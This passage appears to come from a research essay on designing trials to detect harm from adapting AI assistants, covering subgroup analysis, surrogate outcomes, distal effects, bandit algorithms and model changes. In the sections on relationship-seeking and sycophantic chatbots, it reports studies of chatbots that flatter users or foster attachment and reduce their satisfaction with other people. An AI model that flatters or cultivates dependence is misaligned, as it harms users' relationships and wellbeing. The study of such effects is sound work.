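Harm from an assistant may not follow a bell curve. Suppose that adaptation lowers mood by 3 points in 2% of users and raises it by 0.06 points in everyone else. The average effect is zero, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.43, much as in the previous example. But a bell curve that narrow has practically nobody at −3, so the model attributes much of such a result to bad luck. These are the estimates for a harmed user with a measured effect of −3, which in this case is exactly right:

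| Length of the trial | Standard error | Bell-curve model | Model with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs of weeks | 0.5 | −1.3 | −3.0 |
| 2 pairs of weeks | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

In the shorter trial, the usual model estimates a severe harm at only half a point. A model that allows for a small harmed group does much better, but here it is given the group's size and how badly adaptation affects it. In a real trial, researchers would have to estimate both, and 400 users would include only about eight who are harmed.

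Plotting the raw results is a simple safeguard. With eight pairs of weeks, those eight users would form a visible cluster around −3, where the bell curve predicts nobody. With two pairs, about four results would be at −3 or below, compared with one under the bell curve, a difference researchers could easily overlook. They should therefore give users with an extreme result a longer trial, if it is safe to continue, rather than reassure them that their estimate has shrunk.

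### Subgroups chosen in advance

If researchers have some idea of who is at risk, they can name a few subgroups before the trial, such as users with a history of depression or users who live alone. Because they choose the groups before seeing any results, any difference they find is harder to dismiss as chance. They still have to limit the number of groups, because with 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

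Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. In the invented trial of a memory profile, the average over 400 users had a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. For a subgroup of 40, the margin would be about 5.4 points, nearly as large as the 6-point effect. *Threshold-crossing* argues that subgroup analysis in medicine may work for a common trait, but that realistic trials are far too small to examine many rare ones. Researchers can also only choose traits they have thought of. The easily persuaded 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation would have gone unnoticed unless someone had known to look for them.

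### Subgroups found in the data

An algorithm can search hundreds of traits for groups of users who did worse with adaptation. It may find groups that nobody expected, but it will also find groups that did worse only by chance. Senn's 2004 article describes an example from a trial of propranolol, a heart drug, at 31 centres. Overall, 7.2% of patients died on the drug and 9.8% on placebo, but at 10 centres more patients died on the drug. Horwitz and colleagues compared these centres with the other 21, found a significant difference, and concluded that the drug might harm some kinds of patients. However, they had sorted the centres by the same result they then tested. When Senn and Harrell reanalysed the data, the centres differed no more than chance would predict. The centres were so small that about 10 of the 31 should have had more deaths on the drug even if it worked equally well everywhere.

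Researchers can search for harmed groups in one set of users and test for the same harm in another. As a similar safeguard, Kallus's method predicts each person's outcomes using models trained on other people. An assistant with millions of users has plenty of people for a second test. A harmful effect that appears only in the first set is a reason to run another trial, but it doesn't justify warning users.

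### The worst-off tail

Researchers can also look for harm without knowing who is at risk, by comparing the share of users with very low scores in each half of an A/B test. Suppose average wellbeing is 60 out of 100 in both halves, but 8% of users with adaptation score below 20, compared with 5% of those without it. If adaptation made nobody worse off, everyone who scores below 20 with it would also score below 20 without it, so the share could not be higher with adaptation. Adaptation must therefore harm at least 3% of users. Kallus proves the general version of this bound. Researchers should choose the cut-off in advance, for the same reason they should choose subgroups in advance.

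The users whom adaptation affects most may not be the lowest scorers. A user whose score drops from 90 to 50 has lost a great deal but never enters the bottom tail. And if adaptation pushed some users below 20 while lifting as many others above it, the bottom tail could look identical with and without adaptation.

The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of users is more relevant, and Kallus shows how to bound it. In the example where one user in ten lives alone, adaptation harms between 2% and 10% of all users. These users all fall in the worst-affected tenth, so the bad event becomes 20 to 100 percentage points more likely in that group. Even the lower end of this wide range would be alarming, although the average effect across all users was zero.

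### A health coach with seven users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) looked for such a pattern in conversations with a real assistant. Seven students uploaded data from their phones and talked to a health coach built on a language model. The coach could search the web, run code to analyse the data or send emails. The students rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars.

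The researchers then used the records to estimate how other rules for the coach would have performed, such as always using a tool or never using one. When a reply matched the new rule, their method gave it more weight if the coach rarely made that choice in that situation. Always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 for never using one. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations and reduced the score for successful tool use and engagement.

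This illustrates how an average can hide a badly served group, but it is not evidence that the group exists. The researchers divided seven people into four types, so at least one type had only one person, and they give no margins of error for the types. The average gain is also doubtful. When the researchers averaged satisfaction and the other score separately, always using a tool scored slightly lower on both than never using one. It scored higher only in a total that weighted the two scores differently for users with high and low health literacy. The study did not measure anyone's health, so "harm" here means lower ratings and less successful use of tools.

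Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the probability of each tool choice afterwards because the coach had not chosen its tools at random with known probabilities. They acknowledge that this can bias the results. A micro-randomized trial would avoid that problem by setting and recording each probability in advance, but researchers would still need far more than seven people to distinguish a vulnerable group from one dissatisfied student.

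## Do short-term outcomes predict long-term harm?

Users rated the health coach's replies straight away, but any effect on their health would have taken months to appear. Most trials of assistants have this problem. Researchers can measure a proximal outcome, such as mood after a conversation, hundreds of times, while a distal outcome, such as wellbeing a year later, comes late and is usually measured only once. The quick measurement can serve as a *surrogate outcome*, one that stands in for the result that matters, as when doctors check cholesterol instead of waiting years for heart attacks. But a poor surrogate can mislead researchers within days. In Louie and colleagues' trial, students gave their highest ratings to an exercise after which they asked fewer strong questions.

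### When a proximal outcome can stand in for a distal one

In a simple model from Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, an action affects the distal outcome both directly and through something else that it changes along the way. If that something is the proximal outcome and the effects add up, then

effect on the distal outcome = direct effect + (effect on the proximal outcome) × (effect of the proximal outcome on the distal outcome).

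Suppose an assistant's memory profile raises a user's mood after chats by 2 points, and each point of mood adds half a point to her wellbeing three months later. Through mood, the profile raises her wellbeing by 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. But suppose the profile also makes the assistant such good company that she sees her friends less, which lowers her wellbeing by 3 points. The total effect is 1 − 3 = −2 points. A developer who relied on her mood ratings would wrongly conclude that the profile was good for her, even though the ratings are accurate.

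A short-term outcome can stand in for a long-term one if it affects the long-term one by a known and stable amount, and if the assistant's actions don't affect the long-term outcome in any other important way. A correlation between the two is not enough, because cheerful people may rate their chats highly and also be doing well months later, whatever the assistant does.

A short-term outcome can fail to predict long-term harm for three reasons. People may get used to the assistant, so that an early effect fades (habituation). The harm may develop only after the measurement. Or the assistant may affect the long-term outcome in a way that the short-term outcome doesn't capture, as in the example of the neglected friends. Recent trials contain evidence of all three.

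### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by adding a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. They multiplied the vector by five different amounts, or doses, from −1 to +1. At +1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was an unmodified Llama model from Meta.

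Each participant was also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without access to their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

The table compares the positive doses with the negative ones. The first four outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the health scores are in standard deviations.

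| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Lead grew slightly |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) | Measured at start and end |
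| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) | Measured at start and end |

The first row shows habituation. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Developers often train models on preferences from single conversations, and doing so here would have led them to overestimate the relationship-seeking versions' lead at the end of the month almost threefold.

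Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the same time, people felt less understood by the chatbot. Distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the rise may partly be a reaction to the end of the study.

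The wish for future companionship is better evidence of a delayed effect. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version increased this wish, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Both studies randomly assigned participants to versions, so each estimate is a fair comparison. But participants were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them, so differences between the two groups could partly reflect who joined which study.

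The researchers also classified 23% of participants as becoming more distressed at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, a pattern they regard as an early signal of dependency. With only four weekly distress ratings per person, chance alone would put some people in this category. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. Even this result is tentative, because it (p = 0.025) comes from a test for a difference in one direction only.

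None of this led to a measurable change in emotional or social health, which the researchers scored separately using questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The 95% interval for the effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm over four weeks was probably small. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but that advantage shrank too.

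The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters found the conversations more engaging at first, but after a month their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed policy. Only those who discussed policy had improved compared with the single-conversation group. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, though the comparison with that group was not randomized.

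The trial used several doses, so it also provides a small test of surrogate outcomes. The chatbot was most engaging at a dose of +0.5, where attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked. Appeal was therefore a reasonable guide to attachment but a poor guide to health, which relationship-seeking did not detectably change. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.3 on the same scale, near the peak.

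Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or on their health. People did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's apparent memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Memory also shifted their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points, and made AI seem more conscious to them, by 4.5 points. These are averages over a month of short conversations with a chatbot that did not learn from users' approval. The results are somewhat reassuring about memory alone, but much less so about an assistant that has adapted to its user for a year.

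### A drop in wellbeing that did not last

Short-term measures can also suggest harm that does not persist. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most asked for advice about health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the control group on a wellbeing measure that combined ten questionnaires (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). Two to three weeks later, they scored 0.02 points lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

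Discussing a problem is probably less pleasant than discussing a hobby, so if the trial had ended with the conversation, the researchers might have concluded that advice from AI harms people. A follow-up at three weeks is more informative, but it can't rule out consequences that take longer to appear, such as those of leaving a job.

Such consequences are plausible because people acted on the chatbot's advice. At follow-up, 75.6% of the advice groups reported doing so, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% still did. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated or more inclined to report good results, so following advice would be a doubtful surrogate for benefit.

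In half of the advice conditions, the chatbot received the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. This raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7% and wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 points, though wellbeing was no better than in the hobby group. Greater influence would be unwelcome if the advice were bad, but in this study a filter replaced potentially harmful messages, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen.

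Luettgau and colleagues also counted people whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened, and found about 6 to 8% in every condition. By the bounds in the previous section, equal rates of 7% could mean that anywhere from none to 7% of participants were harmed. A figure near zero seems much more likely after one filtered conversation in a general population.

### No effect on four outcomes, and a shift on a fifth

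In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the updated report, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

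The March 2025 version reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users with the same daily use. But the assigned condition affected daily use, which averaged 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. People who spend ten minutes a day on text chat may therefore differ from people who spend ten minutes a day with an engaging voice. Adjusting for daily use is the error that Qian and colleagues warn about in micro-randomized trials.

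People who used the chatbot more did end up lonelier, socialized less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. Many discussions of chatbots and loneliness rely on this kind of pattern, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. For example, a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more talkative, and adjusting for starting scores wouldn't correct for that. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers could randomly ask some heavy users to cut down and compare them with those who weren't asked. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

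*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the same trial that the four outcomes missed. Over the 28 days, participants' preferences for whom to talk to about personal issues shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Searching for further outcomes after a null result increases the risk of a chance finding, but the researchers found something similar in two other experiments. In these, people chose whether to tell a human or an AI about an emotional experience, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes.

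In those experiments, only people who had asked for an AI rated its support as better than a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. A trial that used satisfaction as its proximal outcome would miss this shift among people who were not especially impressed by the AI. The shift may harm someone who stops calling their sister as a result, but it may help people who would otherwise have confided in nobody.

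*Tailored to you* found that after five days of advice from a chatbot, participants were less comfortable asking other people for advice if the chatbot either had no personal information about them or remembered earlier sessions. Participants whose chatbot used their survey answers showed no such drop in comfort with asking friends and experts. The researchers suspect that a chatbot using survey answers seems more like a machine, and therefore less like a replacement for a friend, but they did not test this.

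### Less satisfaction with other people

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an effect that occurs by another path. For three weeks, 1,364 US participants either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or, in a control group, used no chatbot. One version of the chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

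The sycophantic version did well on every immediate measure of appeal, so a developer who tested only those outcomes would release it. People felt more understood by it than by the other two versions, found it more helpful and felt better afterwards. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

But people who had used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations). They spent no less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. In support of this, people in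 the neutral group felt more understood by humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot but not to how understood they felt. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, although the researchers had preregistered it, and a difference this small needs to be replicated. The study tested sycophancy in a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier conversations. If adaptation makes an assistant more agreeable to a user, that agreeableness could have the same effect, but nobody has yet tested both steps together.

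Over longer periods the evidence is only correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were more engaged with their chatbots at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. For intensity of use, multiplying these two links gives a very weak indirect association with wellbeing, −0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03 standard deviations (the fitted model gives −0.02). The researchers measured all three factors at the same follow-up, so isolation could be the reason for the chatbot use. Nearly two thirds of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up.

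### The distal causal excursion effect

All these trials assigned each participant to one condition for the whole study. In a micro-randomized trial, it is harder to see what a single action contributes to a result months later. Qian defines the *distal causal excursion effect* for this purpose. At decision point *t* it is

τ(t) = E[ Y(act at *t* if available) − Y(do not act at *t*) ],

where Y is now the distal outcome, measured once at the end, and everything before and after *t* again follows the trial's own rule. The ordinary causal excursion effect covers only people available at *t*, but this one covers everyone. Anyone who is unavailable counts as zero, because the system would do nothing in either case. If an action adds 10 points for the 80% of people who are available, τ(t) is 8.

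The effect also includes anything the action does to later availability. In Qian's example there are two decision points, and everyone is available at the first. Acting then adds β₁ to the distal outcome but lowers the probability of being available later by ρ₁. At the second decision point, the system acts on available people with probability *p*, which adds β₂. The effect of the first action is therefore

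τ(1) = β₁ − β₂ × p × ρ₁.

Take an exercise app with invented numbers. The first suggestion adds 300 steps to a person's daily average at the end of the trial, and a second would add 400. The app sends the second with probability 0.6 to anyone available. The first suggestion annoys people, though, and the share who switch off suggestions before the second rises by 50 percentage points. The result is

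300 − 400 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 180 steps.

The annoyance leads to 120 fewer steps, a loss that a step count taken half an hour after the first suggestion would not show. If the second suggestion were worth more than 1,000 steps, the first would do more harm than good.

With a harmful action, the same arithmetic works in reverse. Suppose a session with the memory profile lowers final wellbeing by 3 points and a later one would lower it by 4, with the same probabilities. Some users dislike the first session so much that they stop using the assistant and avoid the second. The effect is −3 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.8 points, which is milder than the 3-point harm from the first session alone. Researchers should therefore report the effects on availability and on leaving alongside the distal effect.

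Qian applied the method to the 37 participants in HeartSteps. The analysis covered suggestions from the first five weeks. The distal outcome was average daily steps in the sixth week, used as a proxy for an exercise habit. On average, a suggestion raised this later count by an estimated 69 steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). The estimated effect was 344 steps for a suggestion at the very start (−74 to 761) and changed by −3.4 steps with each further decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). In a more flexible analysis, the estimated effect peaked at the end of the first week and fell to zero around the end of the second.

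Qian reasonably suggests that early prompts may build momentum while later ones reach people who have already formed a habit or stopped paying attention, but each of these three intervals includes zero. The estimates are also too large to take literally, and most of the 69-step effect is probably noise. There were 175 decision points in five weeks, so if effects of that size simply added up, a person who received every possible suggestion would walk about 12,000 more steps a day than a person who received none.

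### One distal measurement per person

HeartSteps had up to 210 proximal outcomes for each participant but only one distal outcome. The invented trial of a memory profile, with 400 users and 40 sessions each, shows what this does to precision. Suppose final wellbeing varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and each session with the profile adds or subtracts the same amount. At even odds, the number of sessions with the profile has a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2 around an average of 20. The standard error for the effect of one session is then

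15 / (√400 × 3.2) ≈ 0.24 points,

and the margin of error is about half a point. That sounds precise, but for 40 sessions the margin is 40 times as large, or about 19 points. The trial could miss a disastrous effect of having memory all the time, because nearly everyone had it for about half of the sessions.

If researchers instead randomly assigned 200 users to have memory throughout and the other 200 to have none, the margin of error for the same comparison would be about 3 points. The micro-randomized trial would need 16,000 users to match that precision. Randomizing each user once is therefore far more efficient for measuring distal harm, though less precise for proximal outcomes such as wrongful agreement. Measuring wellbeing at the start makes both designs more precise. If it explains half of the variation in wellbeing at the end, the margins of error shrink by about 30%.

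The micro-randomized version can still show whether early sessions matter more than late ones, which the simpler trial can't. But that requires splitting an already imprecise estimate by time, as in HeartSteps. With either design, researchers lose a user's only distal measurement if that user doesn't answer the final questionnaire.

### What to measure after a conversation

If researchers have to rely heavily on short-term outcomes, they should choose ones with a plausible link to the feared harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes several for psychosis and other mental-health crises. After a short conversation, researchers would ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would also track participants' sleep that night and their later behaviour.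 Morrin thinks transcripts aren't enough, because people in very different mental states can write similar messages, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

These measures are closer to the feared harm than a thumbs-up is, but nobody has shown that a change in any of them after a conversation predicts a breakdown months later. Each also has innocent explanations:

| Measure | Possible sign of harm | Innocent explanation | Useful addition |
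|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A false belief is hardening | The user has learned something true | A question with a known answer |
| Openness to counterevidence | The user dismisses every objection | The objections are weak | The same strong objection for everyone |
| Urge to continue | Use is becoming compulsive | The task is unfinished | A rating of enjoyment |
| Sleep | Late conversations displace rest | A noisy night | Many nights in each condition |

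Certainty is worth measuring when the feared harm is a delusion, but it would have missed the harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with other people, though they felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. The urge to continue using the assistant is the measure most easily mistaken for success, since many companies would welcome it. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest also asking users about enjoyment, because wanting to use the assistant more while enjoying it less is a better warning sign than either answer alone.

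Sleep is a practical short-term outcome to measure because a watch can record it, it follows an evening conversation within hours, and a poor night can affect the next day. It suits both a micro-randomized trial, with evening sessions as decision points, and an N-of-1 trial. But researchers could not tell from an effect on sleep whether a user was slowly losing friends or skills.

Behaviour can also show what people don't notice about themselves. In *Tailored to you*, participants in all groups described their conversations as equally deep and intimate, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The difference was small, growing each day by about one disclosure per ten sessions, and came from an exploratory analysis. Kirk and colleagues let participants stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time,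 and 44% did. Those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress, which suggests that the two measures capture something in common.

Combining measures of wellbeing into one score for the long-term outcome reduces noise but can conceal a change in one part of life. A narrow measure can also miss such a change. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, measuring only hours of contact would have found no effect. A sensible compromise is one main score plus a few separate outcomes named in advance: time with others, satisfaction with that time, and the number of people whose depression or anxiety gets clearly worse.

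Researchers also have to say beforehand which changes would count as harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that good advice is often meant to change what people believe or do. A user who relies on an assistant to manage a difficult illness has become more dependent on it but may be much better off.

A company that runs many long trials could check its surrogates by plotting, for each trial, the effect on, say, sleep after one week against the effect on wellbeing after six months. If the points lie close to a line, the one-week measure is a useful guide for similar changes to the assistant. Relying on it for a new kind of adaptation would still be risky, because the adaptation might affect wellbeing through a mechanism that none of the earlier changes involved.

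### What would the user have done otherwise?

Even a well-measured distal outcome can't be interpreted without a comparison. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that the same chatbot can be harmful, harmless or helpful depending on what it replaces. In one experiment he describes, 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as the same time with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts did not reduce people's loneliness. The experiment didn't test spending the time with a friend, which might have helped more than any of these. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), brief chats with an AI left people happier than journaling about the same topics. Neither comparison establishes whether a chatbot is better than calling a relative.

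The choice of comparison can also exaggerate a benefit or a harm. Tappin discusses Therabot, a therapy chatbot that improved symptoms over four weeks compared with a waiting list. Being told to wait for treatment may itself make people feel worse, which could account for part of the apparent benefit. Another study found sycophantic chatbots harmful, but in one experiment it compared them with a chatbot instructed to regard the user's conduct as unacceptable. A user's friends would probably be less critical, so that experiment may overstate the harm of consulting a sycophantic chatbot instead of a friend.

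At least two comparisons are useful for an adapting assistant. A developer deciding whether to switch memory on needs to compare the assistant with and without it. A parent or a doctor may want to know whether a person would be better off with no assistant. The two comparisons could give different results. If someone already spends evenings with the assistant instead of with friends, adding memory may do no further harm, even though the person would be better off without the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but the drop in social satisfaction they report is relative to the neutral chatbot.

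What the assistant replaces also differs from person to person. A long conversation may be a relief for a widower who would otherwise lie awake at two in the morning, but it is a loss for a student who would otherwise have gone to dinner with her flatmates. Both could use the assistant for the same number of minutes and give it the same rating. Before a trial starts, researchers could ask participants to keep a diary of what they do during the hours when they would usually use the assistant, and use the diaries to define subgroups. Tappin warns that such evidence is hard to collect and may not stay valid, because widespread use changes the alternatives. For example, a friend whom a user would have called may also be busy talking to a chatbot.

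## What goes wrong when the assistant learns during the trial?

The comparison can also shift because the assistant itself changes during the trial, unlike a statin tablet, which stays the same throughout. By week eight, an adapting assistant has seven weeks of a user's remarks and ratings to draw on, so it differs from the assistant that user had in week one and from the other participants' assistants. An average over all those weeks and people may not describe the assistant that any participant used.

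Health researchers handle learning during a trial by keeping the learning rule fixed and letting the behaviour change. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) treats a learning algorithm as part of the intervention. The protocol sets out in advance what data the algorithm learns from, how it updates its estimates and how it turns them into decisions. The estimates can then change every night, but the researchers normally don't change the rule until the trial ends.

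### Testing an action and testing adaptation

Suppose an assistant can end its replies with a question. In a micro-randomized trial with even odds, each question raises the user's mood by 0.2 points on average. The developer then lets a bandit algorithm decide, and it learns to ask questions 80% of the time because people write back. At that rate users tire of them, and each question now lowers mood by 0.1 points. The average effects per reply are

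fixed at 50%: 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10 points

adapting, at 80%: 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 points.

Asking questions helps at the rate used in the trial, but letting the assistant learn how often to ask does harm. The micro-randomized trial could not have detected this harm because nobody in it received questions 80% of the time.

To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers have to randomize whole *policies*, the rules by which a system chooses its actions over weeks or months. They could give one group an assistant that keeps adapting and another group a frozen copy. Then

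effect of adaptation = average outcome with the adapting assistant − average outcome with the frozen one.

*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) defines much the same quantity for health apps, as the difference between a learning algorithm and a fixed baseline policy. The system can still randomize individual actions within the adapting group, so researchers can study both effects in one trial.

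The result depends on what the frozen copy contains. For new users, a copy from the first day has no information about them, so it is easy to outperform. A tougher comparison is a single fixed rule for everyone, chosen because it worked best for earlier users. If the adapting assistant does no better than this rule, the developer has little reason to accept the risks of fitting it to each person.

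Some health trials already assign a learning algorithm to whole groups. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. In one arm, an algorithm learned when a reminder would get a person to open the app within 30 minutes, which is only a short-term (proximal) outcome.

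### Probabilities that drift towards 0 or 1

Many health apps use a bandit algorithm called *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the best. As evidence accumulates, that probability moves towards 0 or 1, which increases the algorithm's reward but is bad for the trial.

Suppose such an algorithm decides whether to supply a memory profile, and the probability of supplying it has risen to 99%. A user with 40 sessions would then have, on average, less than one session without the profile. To estimate the effect as if the profile were supplied half the time, the analyst would have to count each session without it as 0.5/0.01 = 50 observations, so one bad session could dominate the result. If the probability reached 100%, there would be no sessions without the profile to compare against.

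The usual remedy is to limit how high or low the probability of each action can go. In a later HeartSteps trial, the probability of sending a suggestion had to stay between 20% and 80%. With the same limits, the user above would have about eight sessions without the profile, each counting as 2.5 observations. But the system would also take the apparently worse action at least a fifth of the time, which is acceptable for a walking reminder but not for an action that looks dangerous.

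The analyst also needs to know what each probability was. In one HeartSteps deployment, recent step counts sometimes arrived late, and the algorithm used estimates instead. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues report that the real counts later overwrote these estimates, so nobody could reconstruct some of the decisions. A trial of an assistant should likewise save the exact profile that the model received in each session, even if the user later corrects it.

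### When one user's data changes another's treatment

A few dozen ratings from one person are often too few to learn from, so many algorithms *pool* data from all participants. If ending replies with a question works well for the first hundred users, the next user gets more of these questions. Pooling speeds up learning, but participants are no longer independent, even if they never meet, because an unusual week for a few of them can change the replies everyone else receives.

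Ordinary standard errors assume independent participants. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022), in *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, prove that the usual formula can understate the uncertainty after pooled learning. Their correction, the *adaptive sandwich estimator*, allows for the two ways in which a user affects the result:

total influence = influence of her own data + (her influence on the learned rule) × (the rule's influence on the result).

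The standard error is then calculated from how much this total varies between users. If a slightly different rule would not change the result, the second term is zero and the ordinary formula is correct. The method doesn't require the algorithm's model of its users to be accurate, but it does need many users. It also assumes that the algorithm would settle on one particular rule at each decision point as the number of users grew.

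Some common algorithms don't settle. Zhang, Closser and colleagues show this with an artificial trial that has two rounds. In round one, half of the participants receive an action that has no effect. In round two, the same action lowers the outcome by 0.25 points. Between the rounds, an algorithm called *epsilon-greedy* finds the option that did better and gives it to most people, say 90%. Since the action had no effect in round one, chance alone decides which option that is:

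| Option that chance favoured | Share given the action in round two | Average outcome over both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 90% | −0.1125 |
| No action | 10% | −0.0125 |

If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a trial with 100,000 people has an apparent margin of error of about 0.004, but the results of two such trials could differ by 0.1. Adding participants doesn't help, because the algorithm responds to which option is ahead, however small the lead. Limiting the probabilities doesn't help either, because 10% and 90% are already well away from 0 and 1. Zhang, Closser and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling also fails here.

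A smooth rule does help. It keeps the probability near 50% while the options are nearly tied and raises it gradually as one starts to do better. Every large trial would then produce an average close to −0.0625. The example is simplified, but an assistant could easily meet its conditions. In the first week a memory profile is almost empty and makes little difference, so an algorithm that commits to one option early would be choosing by chance.

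A trial in which one algorithm learns from all the users together also tests only one run of that algorithm. Researchers could instead divide 200 users of the adapting assistant into ten pools of 20, each with its own copy of the algorithm. They could then see whether the copies learn similar rules, though each copy would learn more slowly. Pool size also matters after the trial, because an algorithm that learns from millions of customers may end up with a different rule than one that learned from 200 participants.

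### A new model in the middle of the trial

The provider may also replace the language model underneath the assistant. Unlike learning, this change doesn't come from the protocol's update rule. The nearest precedent is from MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis. During its pilot study, the developers found that the algorithm was getting the time of day wrong. They fixed and tested the algorithm, then released it under a new version number before the study ended. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues point out that the records made it possible to trace every later decision to the corrected version.

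Switching to a new language model during the trial could change every reply. If the adapting and frozen groups switch on the same day, the comparison between them stays fair, but the result averages the effects of adaptation under two models. Suppose adaptation lowers wellbeing by 2 points with the old model and has no effect with the new one. If the switch comes halfway through, the estimated loss may be about 1 point, which is wrong for both models. In an N-of-1 trial, the switch could fall between two periods and be mistaken for an effect of adaptation. What a bandit has learned may also no longer apply, because users who disliked the old model's questions may like the new model's.

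The simplest protection is an agreement with the provider to keep one version of the model available until the trial ends. In a year-long trial, this could mean testing a model that hardly anyone still uses. If the model will change during the trial, researchers should record the version used in every session, move all groups to the new model at the same time, and estimate the effect separately before and after the switch. They also have to watch for changes to the memory system. For example, a three-month trial of ChatGPT that began in May 2026 would have included the new memory process introduced that June.

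### Oralytics, a learning algorithm in a dental trial

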